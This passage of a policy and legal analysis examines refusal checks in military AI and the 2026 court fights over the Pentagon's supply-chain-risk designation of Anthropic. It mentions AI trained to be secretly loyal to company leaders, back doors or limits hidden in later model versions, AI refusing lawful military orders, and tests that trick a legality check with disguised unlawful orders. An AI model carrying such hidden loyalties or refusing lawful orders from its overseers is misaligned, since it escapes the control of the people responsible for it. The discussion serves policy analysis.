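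O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government can show that the agents refuse to break certain core laws. Their main concern is domestic powers such as surveillance and policing, where they fear "AI henchmen" that would obey any order and that the threat of prison wouldn't deter. They leave open whether such a requirement would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the President's interpretation controls, an administration's lawyers could declare an order lawful and have engineers update the agents' legal checks to match.

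Congress would have to define unlawful orders more specifically for machines than it does for soldiers. Maurer's proposed definition includes any order that violates a federal or state law or a treaty. A military judge could apply that definition after months of argument, but a drone could not apply it in seconds. A usable statute might list a few prohibited acts, such as attacking people who have surrendered or using armed drones at polling places, and leave everything else to officers and courts.

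A supplier could build the same check, and it might work equally well. But voters could not repeal it, and the supplier could change it in the next version. Forethought warns that a company's leaders could make military AI secretly loyal to themselves. The access that lets engineers train a model to refuse unlawful orders would also let them train in this loyalty.

Still, one advantage of a supplier's rule is that a president planning a coup cannot remove it without help. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their models and contracts, and that governments require them to do so. This seems the best arrangement if Congress sets the rule, suppliers build it in openly, and independent auditors look for anything else the suppliers have built in.

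The soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders does not support Anthropic's two limits, because soldiers must obey lawful orders and the limits covered some uses that were probably lawful. Graham Parsons, who taught at West Point, defended a wider duty that is a closer parallel. He argued in Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* that military leaders may be ethically obliged to refuse some extraordinary orders, even if those orders are not patently illegal. Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, answered that letting the military decide which circumstances are extraordinary invites insubordination. Her objection is stronger against a rule in software, which would apply one group's idea of "extraordinary" to every weapon at once.

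### Tests of a legality check

Existing experiments mostly use written scenarios, which cannot show whether a short list of prohibitions would work in a weapon. Several further tests could:

- **Clear and doubtful cases.** *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts strikes on purely civilian targets separately from strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses. A narrow check should stop nearly all of the first kind and leave the second to officers.
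- **Mistaken refusals.** To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 lawful orders without a single mistaken refusal. Most of these would have to be simulations.
- **Dishonest commanders.** Testers should give unlawful orders with false explanations, split them into harmless-looking steps and claim that they are part of an exercise.
- **Enemy tricks.** A separate team should try to make the weapon hold fire, using jamming, disguises and false signals.
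- **Comparison with soldiers.** As in tests of targeting, soldiers should face the same scenarios, including when they are tired and short of time.

Testers would have to repeat all of this for each new software version. A check that failed only the test with dishonest commanders could still stop a frightened lieutenant from shooting prisoners, but it would not stop a coup.

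## What the courts allow a government to do to a supplier that refuses

When a supplier insists on a limit, whether in a model's training or only in a contract, the government can buy from someone else or exclude the product from its own systems, including the parts that contractors build. It can also punish the supplier in business unrelated to the military, or compel it to deliver the product without the limit. In 2026 Trump and Hegseth carried out or threatened all four responses against Anthropic, and two federal courts have ruled on most of them.

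Suppose a company makes axles for army trucks. It uses Claude to answer customers' emails and in the diagnostic software it sells with the axles. If the Pentagon merely buys its own AI elsewhere, the company can keep doing both. If the Pentagon excludes Claude from its systems, the company has to take Claude out of the diagnostic software. Under the ban Hegseth announced on February 27, it would also have had to stop using Claude for the emails or risk losing the army's business.

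### Buying from someone else

Civilian control supports this response, since a supplier should not be able to bind elected leaders to terms they reject. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, much like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Judge Lin left that freedom intact in both her rulings. Her March 26 injunction blocked the measures against Anthropic but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other models.

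The government's motive can still make an otherwise lawful choice unlawful. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government may not drop a contractor in retaliation for speech on public matters unless its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. At a hearing before the August ruling, the government's lawyer was asked whether it would be unlawful to end a contract purely to stop criticism of the President. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

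### Two laws against sabotage

Declining to buy Claude does not keep it out of what Palantir and other contractors deliver. To do that, Hegseth used two statutes that let him exclude a "supply chain risk":

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| When did Congress pass it? | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
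| Which court reviews a designation? | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| What happened to Anthropic's designation? | Judge Lin set it aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |

Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress wrote § 3252 because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Agencies have rarely used either power. Lawfare found one publicly reported case, in September 2025, before Anthropic's.

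### Why Judge Lin set one designation aside

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Many defence IT suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough to make a company a potential adversary, Lin reasoned, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

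Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He was supposed to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his six letters to congressional committees. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Emil Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract with Amodei, which made him a poor judge of whether the other side was a saboteur. These failings matter for civilian control because Congress gave the Secretary this power on conditions, and a court that enforces those conditions protects Congress's share of that control.

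Lin concluded that the official reason was a pretext. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for cyber defence. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. The government gave the court no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction, though it might have argued that looking for software flaws is less sensitive than planning strikes.

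Her reasoning is weakest on contractors. She suggested that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. But the rule she cited applies mainly to companies the government has already suspended or moved to bar, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, of which Claude is arguably one. The Pentagon could instead have written a ban on Claude into each contract, though that would have taken longer.

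Thayer thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's conditions create for commanders, but he agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review."

### Why the appeals court upheld the other

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

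On September 25 Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes their opinion at length. The judges read "manipulate" to cover Anthropic's use of training to shape Claude's behaviour, if the result could deny the Pentagon a function. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

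On this reading, Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because the majority was concerned with later versions of Claude. As far as the record shows, Anthropic had not trained the two disputed limits into Claude Gov, so the judges upheld a prediction about models that did not yet exist.

The judges thought it was the Secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Hegseth could have examined each contractor's use of Claude and excluded only the dangerous uses. They accepted that he preferred "a clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of that inquiry.

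The statute's wording supports this reading. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts it listed. The law also concerns risk, so a Secretary need not wait for someone to sabotage a model. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both courts could be right about their own statutes.

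### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government. She argued in her dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage," and so requires subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not aim the law at a supplier's "honest and upfront" insistence on limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

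The three readings would probably classify suppliers as follows:

| What the supplier does | § 3252 as Lin read it | § 4713 as the majority read it | § 4713 as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a back door in the model | A risk | A risk | A risk |
| Trains the model to refuse some tasks and tells the buyer | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
| Puts a limit in the contract that the model does not enforce | Not a risk | A risk, if the Secretary reasonably fears that later versions will enforce it | Not a risk |
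| Declines to sell at all | Not a risk | Not a risk, since there is no product to exclude | Not a risk |

Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss, because every maker of a closed model trains it to do some things and not others. OpenAI runs filters that could block a soldier's request, and these fit the majority's reading of "manipulate" better than anything in Claude Gov does. On that reading, OpenAI is safe from designation mainly because the Secretary is content with it. To designate it, he would have to make a written finding, and a court would check whether the evidence supported it, but the majority found "ample support" for designating Anthropic in a short memorandum.

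Civilian control supports excluding a product more than it supports labeling the maker a security risk to do so. A Secretary who distrusts a model should be able to keep it out of a weapons system, and should answer to Congress and voters if the distrust was foolish. A contract clause barring Claude from the system would be enough, and it would not frighten other suppliers into hiding their reservations. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that had already sided with Anthropic in court, but the complaint seems fair.

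The appeals court majority held that Hegseth had stayed within a statute and the Constitution, but did not decide whether he had been wise or whether suppliers should ever set limits. That is much less than the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, claimed when he said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin did not decide that Anthropic's limits were good policy either. Both courts interpreted statutes and reviewed officials' actions, so neither ruling settles whether such limits help or harm civilian control. Congress could change either result by rewriting a statutory definition.

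Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by late November whether to rehear the case, and the designation remains in force.

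### Punishing the company elsewhere

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic reached far beyond the Pentagon's systems. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban, but never withdrew it and would not agree to an order blocking it. Trump's order to stop using Claude also covered agencies with no national security role, such as the housing finance regulator. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about doing business with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

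Civilian control does not justify this kind of punishment. The principle concerns who directs military force, and how an axle maker answers its emails does not affect any commander's options. The punishment may even weaken civilian control, because Congress and voters learn about military technology partly from companies willing to criticize it.

Anthropic argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

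Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael's memorandum listed its hostility in the press as a factor that raised the risk. The government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

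The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's explanation for the § 4713 designation. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a term he considered essential. The two courts interpreted much of the same evidence differently, although Lin also had to account for the boycott and the government-wide ban.

Amodei refused the term and criticized it in the same statement, so the scope of the measures is better evidence of their motive than the timing. A department worried about the next version of Claude has a reason to remove it from military networks, but no reason to stop an axle maker from using it for emails. The appeals court is therefore probably right that Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems even if it had not criticized the term, and Lin is probably right that Hegseth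 and Trump went further to punish the company.

Lin held that Anthropic had not shown one of its broader claims, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. A president with a lawful reason might be able to give the same order.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the appeals judges held that urgency justified giving notice afterwards. They added that any breach of the statute's notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its arguments and Hegseth had rejected them on June 3. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*,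 reports that Anthropic also challenged the June decision, and the court dealt with both challenges together.

The urgency is difficult to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude in service for about seven more months. The Pentagon could say that it could not remove the model any faster during a war, but in that case giving Anthropic a few days to respond would have done the Pentagon very little harm.

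### Compelling the company to supply

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He did not carry out the threat, and neither court ruled on whether he could have. The Act requires companies to put defence orders first, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The Pentagon routinely uses these priority orders, mostly to get ordinary military goods on time.

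It is less clear that the Act lets the government strike out a supplier's conditions. Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, and that a company cannot use its own terms to avoid a national defence law.

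The legal outcome would also depend on how the supplier enforces its limit. Because Claude Gov's two limits existed only in the contract, the Pentagon would have been demanding the same model on new terms. If the limit were a trained refusal, engineers would have to train a new version, and the company could say it did not make the product the government had ordered. It might also argue that the government was compelling it to express values it rejected. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so the President could not use it to stop the engineers from resigning.

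Lin treated the threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The threat does not prove bad faith, since a department can need a supplier it distrusts, but forcing a suspected saboteur to provide software for military operations would be strange.

Civilian control supports compulsion more than it supports the boycott, because Congress passed the Act and the President answers for using it. The case for compulsion is strongest when the military urgently needs a product that nobody else can supply. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the classified networks, so the government's case was about as strong as it could be. But Hegseth weakened it by telling Anthropic at the same meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from. A company forced to supply a model also has more reason than a willing one to hide a limit in the next version, which is the risk the Pentagon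 cited for excluding Claude.
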